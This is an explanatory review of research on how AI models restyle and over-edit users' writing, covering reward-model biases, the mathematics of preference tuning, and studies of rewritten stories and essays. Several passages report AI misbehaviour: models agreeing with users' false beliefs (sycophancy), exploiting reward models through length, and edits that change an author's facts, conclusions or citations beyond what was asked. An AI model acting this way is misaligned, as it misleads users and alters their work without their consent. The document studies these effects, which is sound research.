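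This result needs some caution because each subject had only 20 questions, and the human grades apply to the questions, not to the separate versions. Teachers also usually expect an argumentative essay to be formal, so many might have marked the casual version down too.

Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, found no such penalty for non-native style in research papers. They had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 conference submissions, once with the varied vocabulary and sentence structure typical of native writers and once with the narrower range typical of non-native ones. Six language models reviewed the papers, and none significantly preferred either version. Both versions were grammatical, whereas Jadhav and colleagues had included phrases such as "2x is becoming 8".

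In another test, on 126 papers, the researchers told the AI reviewers to place "substantial weight" on style and presentation. GPT-5.5 gave the higher score to the native-style version 6.8 times as often as to the other version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 4.3 times as often, and Gemini 3.5 Flash 2.2 times. A model that rates edits mostly judges the writing, so this test is probably closer to its task than an ordinary paper review is.

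Even without that instruction, all six reviewers more often gave the higher score to a version with emphatic claims than to one full of hedges such as "appears" and "tend to", by ratios ranging from 1.3 to 7. The hedged versions were extreme, with 13.6 hedges per thousand words compared with 1.5 in the originals. But adding hedges to the confident version also lowered its scores from all three reviewers tested this way.

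Reward models also penalise hedging. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers. Five reward models then had to choose between those answers and wrong ones, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. In editing, this may be a more serious problem than a preference for formal vocabulary, because a hedge is often part of what the author means. "Might come by" is a hedge, and so is the "perhaps" that a model deleted from the student essay on self-driving cars.

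A model may also favour prose that resembles its own. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) removed the opening summaries from 2,245 human-written résumés and had several models write new ones from the remaining text. Each model then chose between its own summary and the original. They report a bias of 67% to 82% for the major models. By their formula, a bias of 67% means a model picks its own summary about 84% of the time when the two are of equal measured quality. Instructing the models to disregard the source, or having several models vote, reduced the bias by 17% to 63%. The models wrote new summaries rather than editing the originals, so their summaries could also have won by mentioning different things.

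When a model rewrites an existing text, the advantage can disappear. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) compared human-written documents with versions a model produced when given the prompt "Please rewrite the following text". A model that judged how relevant each document was to a search gave the two versions very similar scores. But relevance depends on content, and the same model might have answered differently if asked which version read better.

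Reward models respond to the styles of particular AI models too, but weakly. Fein and colleagues measured how closely 4,800 answers matched the style of each of ten language models, relative to the other nine. Ignoring direction, the correlation with the reward models' scores averaged about 0.1 and was 0.2 to 0.4 for some styles. Some of these styles went with higher scores and others with lower ones, so there was no general bonus for sounding like an AI.

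Human raters do not always prefer the same writing as language models. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two human annotators compared 30 pairs of answers with the same content, one formatted and one in plain prose, and preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average. Four of five language models preferred it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found a similar gap for whole research papers. In the 15 pairs where model reviewers had most favoured an AI-written paper over a human one, human annotators chose the human paper in 57% of their judgments and the AI paper in 33%. Both samples are tiny, and the papers in each pair differed in content as well as style. But a developer who replaces human raters with models may get a stronger preference for polish than people have.

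### Scoring an edit

One edit of a message in African American Language (AAL) might correct the typos and keep the author's grammar, while another converts the whole message to mainstream English. If a reward model scored these edits the way Mire and colleagues' models scored the translated answers, it would score the conversion higher, and preference tuning would then make such conversions more common. Asking the AI to fix only errors might not prevent this, because the reward model could treat a missing "is" as an error the first edit missed.

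None of these researchers scored edits, however. Mire and colleagues' requests were mostly ordinary questions, with nothing to indicate that the answer should be in the user's own dialect. An editing request includes the source text and an instruction, and the RMGAP results suggest that such instructions have some influence on scores. A reward model that favours mainstream English in an answer about blood tests might still favour a light correction when the user asks only for that.

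To test whether a reward model favors formal edits, researchers could take an informal message that a person really wrote, pair it with a request to fix only the errors, and have the model score two error-free edits with the same meaning, one casual and one formal. Scoring the unedited message too would help separate the points an edit gains by correcting errors from those it gains by changing the register.

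## How training enlarges a slight preference, and which stage is responsible

Preference tuning can turn raters' slight preference into a much stronger one in the model, because it raises the probability of whatever scores higher. If raters chose the more formal of two edits 52% of the time, a model that merely matched them would write the formal one 52% of the time. That would do little harm, and few users would notice. A tuned model can write the formal one far more often, and how much more often depends partly on a setting that developers choose to address other problems.

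### From a choice rate to a habit

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, the equation LMSYS used to rank chatbots. For two answers to the same request, A and B, it gives:

probability that a rater chooses A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores mean an even split. Turned round, the formula converts a choice rate into a score gap:

score of A − score of B = ln (share choosing A ÷ share choosing B)

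Juzek and Ward's raters chose the abstract with more words typical of AI 52.4% of the time. A reward model that fitted those choices perfectly would score that abstract higher by ln(0.524 ÷ 0.476), or about 0.096.

Developers want the tuned model to earn high scores without drifting too far from the model they started with, so they train it to maximise:

average score − β × distance from the old model

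The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. β (beta) is the strength of the pull towards the old model. A large β keeps the model close to its old habits, and a small one lets it chase the score. The best possible compromise has an exact form, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives as:

new probability = old probability × e^(score ÷ β) ÷ Z

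Z is a total over all possible answers to the request, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. It is the same for every answer, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

new odds of A over B = old odds × e^(score gap ÷ β)

With a gap of 0.096, the odds of the favoured style grow by a factor of about 2.6 when β is 0.1 and about 6.8 when β is 0.05. A model that had used both styles equally often would now use the favoured one 72% of the time in the first case and 87% in the second. These figures depend on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

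Direct preference optimisation (DPO) enlarges the same preferences, even though it needs no separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives the method by substituting the exact solution into the Bradley–Terry formula, so DPO aims at the same optimum as training with a separate reward model.

A β of 0.1 amounts to raising the raters' odds to the tenth power. Suppose that 80% of the time, raters choose an edit that corrects a glaring error over one that misses it. Those odds are 4 to 1, and 4 to the tenth power is more than a million, so the ideal model would almost never miss the error. The remaining edits would all be about equally correct, and a slight preference for one style could then determine which of them the model usually wrote.

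The uncertainty grows too. The 95% interval for Juzek and Ward's result ran from roughly 49% to 55%, and at a β of 0.1, those rates would multiply the odds by 0.67 and 7.4. Their experiment is therefore compatible with training that makes the words anywhere from somewhat rarer to far more common.

### When a trait grows and when it shrinks

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this kind of training makes a trait more common. The paper is about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but the proof holds for any trait that an answer either has or lacks. The trait becomes more common exactly when the average value of e^(score ÷ β) is higher for answers with the trait than for answers without it. When the pull towards the old model is strong (large β), it is enough to compare the two groups' average scores.

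Raters can therefore choose formal edits more often than not without making a model more formal. Suppose that nine out of ten formal edits win 60% of their comparisons with casual ones, while the tenth is so stiff that it wins only 2%. Formal edits then win 54% of the time overall. But the one large loss outweighs the nine small wins, so the formal edits' average score is slightly lower than the casual ones'. Gentle tuning would make the model a little less formal. At a β of 0.1 the result reverses, because tuning nearly eliminates the stiff edit and multiplies the odds of each of the others, relative to a casual edit, by almost 58. An overall choice rate such as 52.4% is not quite enough to predict even the direction of the change.

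By the same proof, the change also depends on how much the old model's answers vary in the trait. It is largest when some answers have the trait and others don't, and it shrinks towards zero when nearly all have it or nearly all lack it. At a β of 0.1, the 52.4% preference would raise a style's share of answers from 50% to 72%, but from 90% to only 96%. If the example answers in supervised fine-tuning have already made a model almost uniformly formal, preference tuning can add little more formality, however much the raters like it.

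Shapira and colleagues then checked the prediction on factual questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. On 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As they drew more replies, the winner was sycophantic more often on those questions and less often on the rest.

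So optimisation followed the reward model's scores in both directions, question by question. This is mildly encouraging for editing. If a reward model scores light corrections higher when users ask only for fixes, tuning will make the model more restrained on those requests, whatever the reward model scores highly elsewhere.

Real training only approximates the ideal optimum. Shapira and colleagues point out that developers have a limited number of comparisons, a reward model too small to fit every preference, and a limited tuning budget. A reward model trained on a modest sample could easily miss a 52.4% preference, or find one that isn't there. Repeated rounds of tuning, however, enlarge a preference further. Suppose developers tune a model twice at a β of 0.1, with raters of the same tastes, and the second round keeps the model close to the result of the first. The two factors of 2.6 multiply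 to 6.8, the same as a single round at a β of 0.05.

### Answer length and lists

Length is the best-documented case of a small preference growing into a large effect. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tuned a small Google model to summarise Reddit posts, using reward models trained on human comparisons. The summaries raters chose were only slightly longer than those they rejected, but after tuning, the model's summaries were about twice as long as before. The models are old and tiny by current standards, but the finding has lasted. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) calls length one of the most prevalent and best-documented ways models exploit a reward, although it reports no new experiment on this.

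Summarising someone's post is a transformation task, so the same experiment has some bearing on users' own text. Raters slightly favoured summaries that copied wording from the post, and after tuning, the longest sequence of text shared by a summary and its post was twice as long. Eisenstein and colleagues count this as another case of training greatly enlarging a slight preference. But the summaries had also doubled in length, so the share of copied text may have changed little. In principle, tuning could as easily make a model keep more of an author's wording as less.

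A second experiment, on an assistant's replies in conversation, is harder to fit to the formula. About 8% of both the chosen and the rejected replies in the preference data were lists, so raters showed no overall preference for lists and there was apparently nothing for tuning to enlarge. Yet after tuning, roughly half of the model's replies were lists. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that tuning moves a model towards kinds of answer that the reward model has rarely seen and scores unreliably. If they are right, a habit can grow far larger than the worked numbers imply, or appear even when raters have no preference for it.

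They also tried averaging five reward models, each built on a separately trained language model, hoping that their errors would cancel out. The averaged scores produced better answers, but the summaries still got longer and lists still became more common, because all five reward models made the same mistake. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) has since proved that averaging removes errors that reward models make independently but leaves any bias they share. If raters preferred formality, every reward model trained on their choices would learn that preference, so averaging would not remove it.

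No comparable experiment has tracked how register changes during tuning. The evidence about register comes from comparing base models with the finished assistants built from them.

### The grammar of base models and assistants

The most detailed comparison is *Do LLMs write like humans?* by Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024). They collected 12,000 English texts, including podcast transcripts, blogs, film scripts, news and academic articles. They gave six models roughly the first 500 words of each text and asked for 500 more in the same style, tone and diction. Then they counted 66 features of grammar and style in the models' continuations and in the human author's own. Four of the models were versions of Meta's Llama 3, with a base model and an assistant in each of two sizes. The other two were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini.

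The Llama base models, unlike the assistants, used most features at close to human rates. The assistants used present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", two to five times as often as people did, and nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") 1.5 to 2 times as often. For GPT-4o the differences were very large, with a Cohen's d of 1.38 for participial clauses and 1.23 for nominalisations. The larger Llama assistant was no closer to human style than the smaller one.

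The assistants wrote in a peculiar style that overlaps with formal English. Their prose was dense and noun-heavy, as formal writing typically is, even when the text they were continuing was informal. This is better evidence about register than lists of favourite words are, though some of the vocabulary also suggests formality, since the assistants used certain obscenities less than a hundredth as often as people did. Reinhart and colleagues also found differences from formal writing. GPT-4o used the passive without a named agent, which is common in academic prose, about half as often as people. It also used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people and put "tapestry" in 23% of its texts, and both words would be out of place in a business letter.

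The base models wrote much more like people, so the internet text from their original training can't be the whole explanation. Something in the later training changed their style, but Reinhart and colleagues could not say what. They mention raters' preferences and the tasks in the example answers as possible causes, and note that developers do not publish enough about the process to separate the two.

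### What AI detectors pick up

Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, went further by examining the models' internals. They took the openings of 500 human texts, split equally among college essays, news articles, scientific abstracts, fiction and opinion pieces. For each opening, they compared the human author's continuation with one by a base model and one by the assistant built on it, keeping only continuations similar in length to the human one.

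They ran the texts through several AI detectors, programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a text. Pangram, the most accurate in their tests, flagged 98.5% of the assistants' texts and 9.2% of the base models'. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. Since a machine wrote both sets, the detectors were mostly responding to something the later training added.

Part of the gap comes from the way Anand and colleagues prompted the models. They told the assistants to write an essay or a story with a given opening, but gave the base models only raw text to continue. When three of the assistants received the raw text too, their detection rates were still 31, 51 and 90 percentage points above those of their base models.

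To locate the style inside a model, the researchers recorded its activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it writes each word. They averaged these over 25 texts by the assistant and subtracted the average over 25 texts by the base model, which gave a single direction pointing from base model to assistant. They then removed that direction from the assistant's activations while it wrote. Pangram's flagging rate fell by 73 to 98 points in seven of the 11 models listed in their results, although their summary counts eight. Removing random directions lowered the rate by at most 1.6 points. The researchers had used Pangram to choose which layer of the model to take the direction from, which favours large drops in Pangram's rate. The flagging rate of another detector, Binoculars, fell by 11 to 59 points in the same seven models.

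A detector can flag a chatty answer that has an assistant's typical phrasing and pass a stiff letter by a solicitor, so its scores don't measure register. The rewritten examples are more informative here than the percentages. In one story about rain, the assistant's version had a "majestic cumulonimbus", while the version without the direction ran "The rain fell so hard that they were like little waterfalls." An opinion piece lost its section heading and its reference to a "Holy Grail" but kept its argument. A college essay became plainer but also ungrammatical, with phrases like "that's change". An AI judge marked the altered texts down for fluency by about three-quarters of a point on a five-point scale. Polish and correctness seem to depend on some of the same mechanisms in these models. If so, a developer who wanted a model to fix grammar but leave a casual tone alone could not do it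 just by removing the polish.

### Which stage leaves the mark

The open model families Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 include a saved version from each stage of training: supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning by DPO, and a final round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Anand and colleagues repeated their removal at every stage. The numbers below are the resulting falls in Pangram's flagging rate, in percentage points. A negative number means the rate rose.

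| Genre | Tülu, fine-tuned | Tülu, preference-tuned | Tülu, finished | OLMo, fine-tuned | OLMo, preference-tuned | OLMo, finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| College essays | 51.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −6.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Fiction | 56.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| News | 12.3 | 12.0 | 28.3 | −23.3 | 3.0 | 11.0 |
| Opinion | 36.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Abstracts | 59.1 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 9.4 | 22.0 | 14.0 |

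Anand and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning generally has the strongest effect, and that later stages add to it in some genres, especially news and abstracts. The Tülu columns fit this conclusion fairly well, but the OLMo columns do not, because removing the direction after fine-tuning made Pangram flag more text in four of five genres.

The table also measures how much of the flagging the removal can undo, rather than how much each stage contributes. Pangram flagged 99% of the finished Tülu model's texts, and the removal barely changed that. The zeros in the Tülu columns therefore can't mean that the AI-like style had gone, or that preference tuning had added nothing to it. Later training may have spread the style over many directions, so that removing one had little effect. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons cannot attribute the style to a single ingredient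 of training.

*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of each stage more directly, though for variety rather than register. Successive versions of a larger OLMo model continued short stories from *The New Yorker*. Human authors tend to dwell on one subject for a few sentences and then jump to another. The base model's continuations were 8.0% less uneven in this respect than the human ones. The gap grew to 15.1% after supervised fine-tuning and 22.2% after preference tuning, so the two stages contributed about equally. The first increase is less certain than the second because the prompt format also changed between the base model and the fine-tuned one.

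One of their results is more relevant to users' own text. They also used amateur stories from a public website and from writing workshops. The human-written stories from *The New Yorker* differed sharply in style from the amateur ones. By the end of training, the differences in style between the model's continuations of stories from the three sources had shrunk by more than 90%.

The balance between stages can also shift with the training data. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared two versions of Olmo 3 trained through the same stages on different data. They had each version answer every request 16 times and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Losses of variety are given as percentages of the base model's.

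| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 62% lost | 4% lost | 4% regained |
| Instruct | 38% lost | 23% lost | 5% lost |

The example answers for Think came from two other models, while those for Instruct came from a wider range of sources. Karouzos and colleagues argue that the narrow examples had already removed most of the variety in Think, so preference tuning had little left to remove. Shapira and colleagues' proof gives reason to expect this. A third version, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and coding, kept 93% of its variety, so that stage alone is unlikely to have caused the loss.

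Variety of meaning is very different from register. The Olmo assistants' answers converged on the same content, but their vocabulary stayed at least as varied as the base model's. Still, both studies make it doubtful that any one stage is responsible in every model.

### Example answers and ratings

On this evidence, example answers matter a good deal in most models and may matter more than ratings in some. That would weaken the usual explanation for why assistants sound so polished. It would also limit how much better instructions for raters could help, because raters choose only among the edits that the fine-tuned model proposes.

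Ratings may still affect style indirectly, because other AI models now write many of the example answers. Those for Olmo 3 Instruct include text by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had already tuned on preferences, so raters who never saw an Olmo answer may have helped to shape its style. There is also some evidence for a direct influence. Li and colleagues cite Hamilton and Mimno (2026), who traced the names, settings and professions that recur in AI stories to preference data rather than to the original training text.

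Counting Reinhart and colleagues' grammatical features in each saved version of Tülu and OLMo would be a simple way to find out when the noun-heavy style appears. But outsiders can compare training stages only in open models, and the answer might not hold for the assistants most people use. *Not X, but When* (2026) counted a construction that Chinese readers regard as a tic of AI writing. Human writers used it 0.94 times per 10,000 characters, and tuned commercial models used it 2.38 to 8.68 times. Twelve open models, including base, fine-tuned and preference-tuned versions of Tülu and OLMo, used it 0 to 1.41 times, and ten of them used it less than half as often as the lowest-scoring commercial model. Whatever gave the commercial models this habit was largely missing from the open ones.

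Except for the Reddit summaries, all of these measurements come from text that a model wrote from scratch. They support the third link but don't show whether the habit carries over to edits, where the model starts with the author's sentences and could leave most of them unchanged.

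## What models change in a user's text

Models also tend to polish text that people have already written, at least when the request leaves room for it. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), van Nuenen tested this in March 2026 on 300 personal stories, using GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These were among the leading commercial models at the time, but newer models have since overtaken them.

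### Personal stories

The stories averaged 244 words and included Reddit posts, written recollections and transcripts of oral histories. Each model received every story three times, with a different request each time, which produced 2,700 rewrites:

- "Please improve the following story while preserving its meaning."
- "Please rewrite the following story."
- "Please improve the following story while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone."

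These requests are all open-ended, and the second asks for new wording, so it would be unfair to call the changes over-editing. The experiment is about the direction in which models change a text when free to choose.

Van Nuenen measured 13 features of style before and after. With the first request, all three models moved all 13 features in the same direction. The largest and most telling changes, averaged over the models, were these:

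| Feature | Change after "improve" |
|---|---|
| Contractions | −31% |
| First-person pronouns | −9% |
| Function words ("the", "of", "I") | −8% |
| Average word length | +9% |
| Emotion words | +14% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +53% |
| Commas | +67% |
| Dashes | +326% |

The figure for dashes looks large because the original stories had so few. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%.

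Longer words and fewer contractions are typical of formal writing. First-person pronouns fell by almost the same percentage as function words in general, a category that includes pronouns. The models therefore don't seem to have singled out "I" and "my", and the drop may not be a separate sign of formality.

The increase in emotion words doesn't fit well with the idea that models simply make text more formal. Some of the increase may arise because Van Nuenen counted emotion words per 100 words, and cutting function words raises the share of every other kind of word. Even so, a business letter would have fewer emotion words than a confession on Reddit. When these models edit a personal story, the result seems closer in style to a magazine essay than to an office memo.

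One of the paper's examples is a story about the end of a relationship. Asked to improve it, GPT-5.4 corrects some real mistakes, such as "everyday" for "every day", and splits one long, breathless sentence about the break-up into three. It also expands contractions, so "We'd been friends since year 9" becomes "We had been friends since Year 9", "I'm absolutely broken" becomes "I am absolutely broken", and "I can't stop crying" becomes "I cannot stop crying". The new sentences are correct and the facts barely change, but a teenager in tears is unlikely to write "cannot". Van Nuenen chose examples with large changes, so most rewrites by this model were probably milder.

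GPT-5.4 changed the text least of the three models. Its average effect across the 13 features, ignoring direction, was a Cohen's d of 0.60, compared with 1.29 for Claude and 1.45 for Gemini. These averages are rough because van Nuenen calculated d differently for contractions, pronouns and emotion words than for the other ten features. GPT-5.4 and Gemini merged sentences, leaving four or five fewer per story, while Claude added nine.

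The word "improve" did not cause the changes. The average effect was 1.11 with "improve" and 1.16 with "rewrite", and every feature moved in the same direction with both. The models differed, however: GPT-5.4 changed more when told to rewrite (0.78), and Claude changed less (1.15). The experiment did not include human editors, so it does not show how they would have responded to the same requests.

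### Asking a model to preserve the author's voice

Asking models to preserve the author's voice and emotional tone reduced the average effect to 0.76, 32% smaller than with "improve" alone. This is still close to what researchers conventionally call a large effect.

Asking models to preserve the user's voice reduced some changes much more than others. The increases in emotion words and word length shrank by about 55%, but the decreases in first-person pronouns and function words shrank by only 10 to 15%. Van Nuenen suggests that users can limit a model's additions more easily than its deletions. Contractions are an exception. Models usually removed them, but when asked to preserve voice, GPT-5.4 and Claude used slightly more of them than the original writers had.

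A rewrite can keep contractions and still change the writer's voice, as one of Claude's did. The user had noticed that a stranger online was using the name "disgusting trash" and "became worried". Claude replaced the worry with "Something inside me shifted." and later added "Even strangers. Maybe especially strangers." The user had mentioned strangers, but without this dramatic pause. Because the rewrite is quite intimate and full of contractions, a measure of formality might show little wrong with it, but it gives the user a literary manner that the original doesn't have.

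Claude's rewrites also became more like one another when the request mentioned voice. Van Nuenen compared how much the stories varied on 58 features of style. Claude's rewrites varied less than the originals on 78% of the features when the request was to "improve" the stories, and on 95% when it was to preserve voice. GPT-5.4 showed no such increase, and Gemini showed only a slight one. Perhaps the request to preserve voice leads Claude to write in what it treats as an expressive personal voice, whoever the author is, but van Nuenen calls any such explanation speculative.

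### Formal and informal originals

If models move every text towards one preferred register, they should change informal stories most and might make formal ones less formal. Van Nuenen found some signs of this. Oral histories lost the most contractions (d = −1.15), followed by Reddit posts (−0.53), while the written recollections, which had the fewest to begin with, hardly changed (−0.11).

Van Nuenen goes further and concludes that the recollections gained a few contractions. The −0.11 indicates a loss, but the paper's supplement reports a gain for GPT-5.4. It also reports that GPT-5.4 added contractions to the Reddit posts, which already had the most of the three groups. If the edits moved all texts towards a common middle, the Reddit posts would have lost contractions. The idea of a common middle therefore fits the oral histories and the recollections better than it fits the Reddit posts,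 and it may not describe all three models.

The change in register could be partly due to turning speech into writing. Transcripts contain habits of speech that few people would keep in writing. For example, the finance chief of a health insurer talked about what costs are "gonna" be. Gemini changed this to "accurately forecasting healthcare costs", an edit that most editors preparing the interview for print would also have considered.

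### Matching a rewrite to its source

Van Nuenen also checked whether a program could match each rewrite to its original by style alone. The program compared the rewrite with all 300 originals on measurements such as word length and the variety of letter sequences, then picked the closest. It was right for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's. Random guessing would be right 0.3% of the time. A second set of measurements, based on whole words, gave similar results.

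A human reader would find this task easy because the rewrite tells the same story as its source. The program could use only style, and two of the models left almost none of the original style for it to recognise. But the result is hard to interpret without a comparison with human edits, because in a story of only 244 words, even a careful human edit might shift these measurements enough to make the program fail.

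The rewrites were also more predictable than the originals. Van Nuenen measured this with GPT-2, an old and small language model. Its perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text, fell by 23% for GPT-5.4's rewrites, 9% for Claude's and 5% for Gemini's. The three models ranked in the opposite order on the other measures. Correcting misspellings also makes a text more predictable, so lower perplexity does not necessarily mean a loss of voice.

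### Student essays

Fix-only requests are a harder test, because the user has ruled out polishing. Abdulhai and colleagues, who also ran a writing trial with 100 people, examined such requests using ArgRewrite-v2, a collection of essays by 86 university students. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, the students wrote newspaper-style opinion pieces for or against self-driving cars. They revised their drafts after an expert commented on each one.

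The researchers gave the first drafts to three smaller commercial models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku), with and without the expert's comments. They could then compare each model's revision with the student's own.

When given a general request to revise the essay, the models cut pronouns by 40 to 60% and used 57 to 90% more adjectives. The students' own revisions typically changed the frequency of any word class by less than 5%. The models also used 37 to 54% more positive words and 24 to 38% more negative ones, according to the same dictionary of emotion words that van Nuenen used. Both studies found that models add emotional vocabulary while removing some of the author's presence. Pronouns fell much more in the essays, perhaps because "I believe" is easier to delete from an argument than "I" is from a story about a break-up.

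The results for "minimal" edits appear almost as bad, with 31 to 56% fewer pronouns and 40 to 87% more adjectives, but the models weren't asked to edit minimally. According to the paper's appendix, the request was to "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count," which limited length but didn't ask for only necessary changes. By one measure, Claude Haiku replaced more of the students' vocabulary with this request than with the general one. These results therefore don't show whether models ignore instructions to edit lightly, although van Nuenen and others may cite them for that purpose.

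### The request to fix grammar

The remaining fix-only request was "Revise this essay for grammar." Its effects depended heavily on whether the model also received the expert's comments.

Abdulhai and colleagues measured changes in vocabulary with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares how often each word occurs in two texts. A score of 0 means no difference. The students' own revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. The models' average scores were as follows:

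| Request, with or without comments | Claude Haiku | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite at a similar length, with comments | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Revise for grammar, with comments | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Revise for grammar, without comments | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

Without the comments, the grammar request changed the students' vocabulary about as much as the students' own revisions had. That is a lot for a grammar check, since the students were reworking their arguments and some added whole paragraphs. But it is far less than the wholesale replacement that the general results suggest.

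The shift in meaning was smaller still. Given the grammar request without comments, Gemini shifted the essays by 0.04 on the researchers' scale and GPT-5 mini by 0.05. Given the request to rewrite at a similar length, also without comments, Gemini shifted them by 0.35 and GPT-5 mini by 0.24.

In the comments, the expert asked for better claims, evidence and reasoning, but the request was only for grammar edits, so a model that added an argument might have been following the expert. Abdulhai and colleagues included the comments to make the task more realistic and to reduce the models' tendency to make essays alike, but for a grammar request they seem to have had the opposite effect. The finding that models distort meaning even when told to fix grammar therefore comes largely from requests that also contained reasons to change the content.

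### One accident and one conclusion

The published examples help show how the requests differ. They probably come from the runs with comments, because the grammar edits contain new arguments.

One student's essay begins with a real accident, in which friends "swerved on a windy and slippery road into a tree". Given the general request, GPT-5 mini made the road icy and attributed the crash partly to "impaired driving judgment". The student had listed alcohol among the things that can affect drivers, but never suggested that these friends were impaired. When asked for a similar word count, the model added that the accident "has haunted me". The grammar edit did not change the facts of the accident, but it gave the essay a new final sentence.

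In a grammar edit, GPT-5 mini changed the conclusion of another essay. The student had argued that trials of self-driving cars were already proving them more dangerous than they were worth. The original conclusion called the cars "more of a hindrance to society than a help" and recommended better human-driven cars and driver education instead. GPT-5 mini limited the objection to "the near term" and also recommended "cautious, well-regulated testing". The edited conclusion called for patience instead of rejecting the technology, and it endorsed the trials that the student had cited as a warning. The student's own revision kept the original conclusion word for word.

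However, students sometimes changed their own conclusions. The student who wrote about the accident was wary of self-driving cars at first, but ended up arguing that society should not popularise them. That may be a bigger change than the model made to the other essay. A measure of how much a text changed cannot distinguish a writer's change of mind from a change an editor made without asking, and only the second is a fault in editing.

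### Whether the meaning survives

Van Nuenen concludes that the rewritten stories largely kept their meaning, while Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that models significantly alter meaning. Both studies used versions of MiniLM, an embedding model that turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists.

The studies disagree mostly because they compared their scores with different things. On a scale where 1 means identical, the rewrites van Nuenen collected from GPT-5.4 averaged 0.90 similarity to their originals, and those from Claude and Gemini about 0.85. Random pairs of stories scored 0.22. The rewrites are very faithful by that standard, but it is a low one, because any recognisable version of a story will be closer to the original than an unrelated story is. Abdulhai and colleagues compared the models with students revising the same essays,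 and the students' revisions moved much less and in more varied directions. The models' revisions mostly moved the same way, into an area of the researchers' map of meaning where there had been no student essays.

Several other differences may also have made changes in meaning less likely in Van Nuenen's study. Van Nuenen's main request asked the models to preserve the story's meaning, while the general request for the essays did not. Van Nuenen also used the companies' more capable models, while Abdulhai and colleagues used smaller ones. Finally, a personal story has no thesis for an edit to reverse, whereas changing a single word can make an essay lose its point.

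Embeddings are poor at detecting this kind of change because they mainly capture what a text is about. Two sentences that weigh the benefits of self-driving cars against the drawbacks may score as very similar even if they reach opposite conclusions. A high similarity score therefore rules out a change of subject but not a change in the writer's position. Losing the "might" in the message about the sister's car would barely affect the score.

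Van Nuenen's counts suggest that the edits changed the stories in ways that matter to their writers. Phrases of hindsight, such as "looking back", and abstract nouns, such as "realization", became more common (d = 0.49 and 0.58), while causal words, such as "because", became rarer (−0.47). A writer who was describing events as they happened may come across as having already drawn a lesson from them. When the request mentioned voice, the shift towards abstract nouns mostly disappeared, but the effects on hindsight and causal words remained at 0.33 and −0.39.

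Together, the two studies support a narrower claim than either study's conclusion. Given an open-ended request, models usually keep the subject and main events but change the tone and emphasis, and sometimes the facts or the argument. They change much less when asked only to fix grammar, at least in opinion pieces that were already fairly formal.

### A copy editor, Grammarly and a university's GPT

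Neither study tested whether the extra changes made the text better. August, Gray and colleagues (2026) examined this on a small scale in *Does ChatGPT enhance equity for global health publications?* They took eight paragraphs from two draft papers by Ugandan health researchers and compared edits by a professional copy editor, the free version of Grammarly, and U-M GPT, the University of Michigan's private service. In October 2024, U-M GPT ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

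The request combined a long list of errors to fix with an instruction to improve "clarity, readability, flow, and style". Like the copy editor, the model therefore had permission to polish. It used that permission much more freely:

| Type of change | U-M GPT | Copy editor | Grammarly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Grammar | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Punctuation, spacing and capitals | 14 | 4 | 0 |
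| Readability | 83 | 21 | 5 |
| Unclear passages flagged | 0 | 7 | 0 |

The researchers judged 51 of the model's 83 readability changes to be improvements (61%), 20 to be neutral and 12 to be harmful. They judged 19 of the copy editor's 21 changes to be improvements. The model made more than twice as many improvements as the copy editor, but the author would have to find them among 32 neutral or harmful changes. U-M GPT did not mark its changes, and the researchers needed about half an hour per paper to produce a version that showed them.

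The model also deleted ten pieces of key information from one paper, including citations and a reference to a table. August and colleagues left these deletions out of their totals because they had not planned a category for them. For a scientific author, a missing citation could be more serious than any of the awkward sentences.

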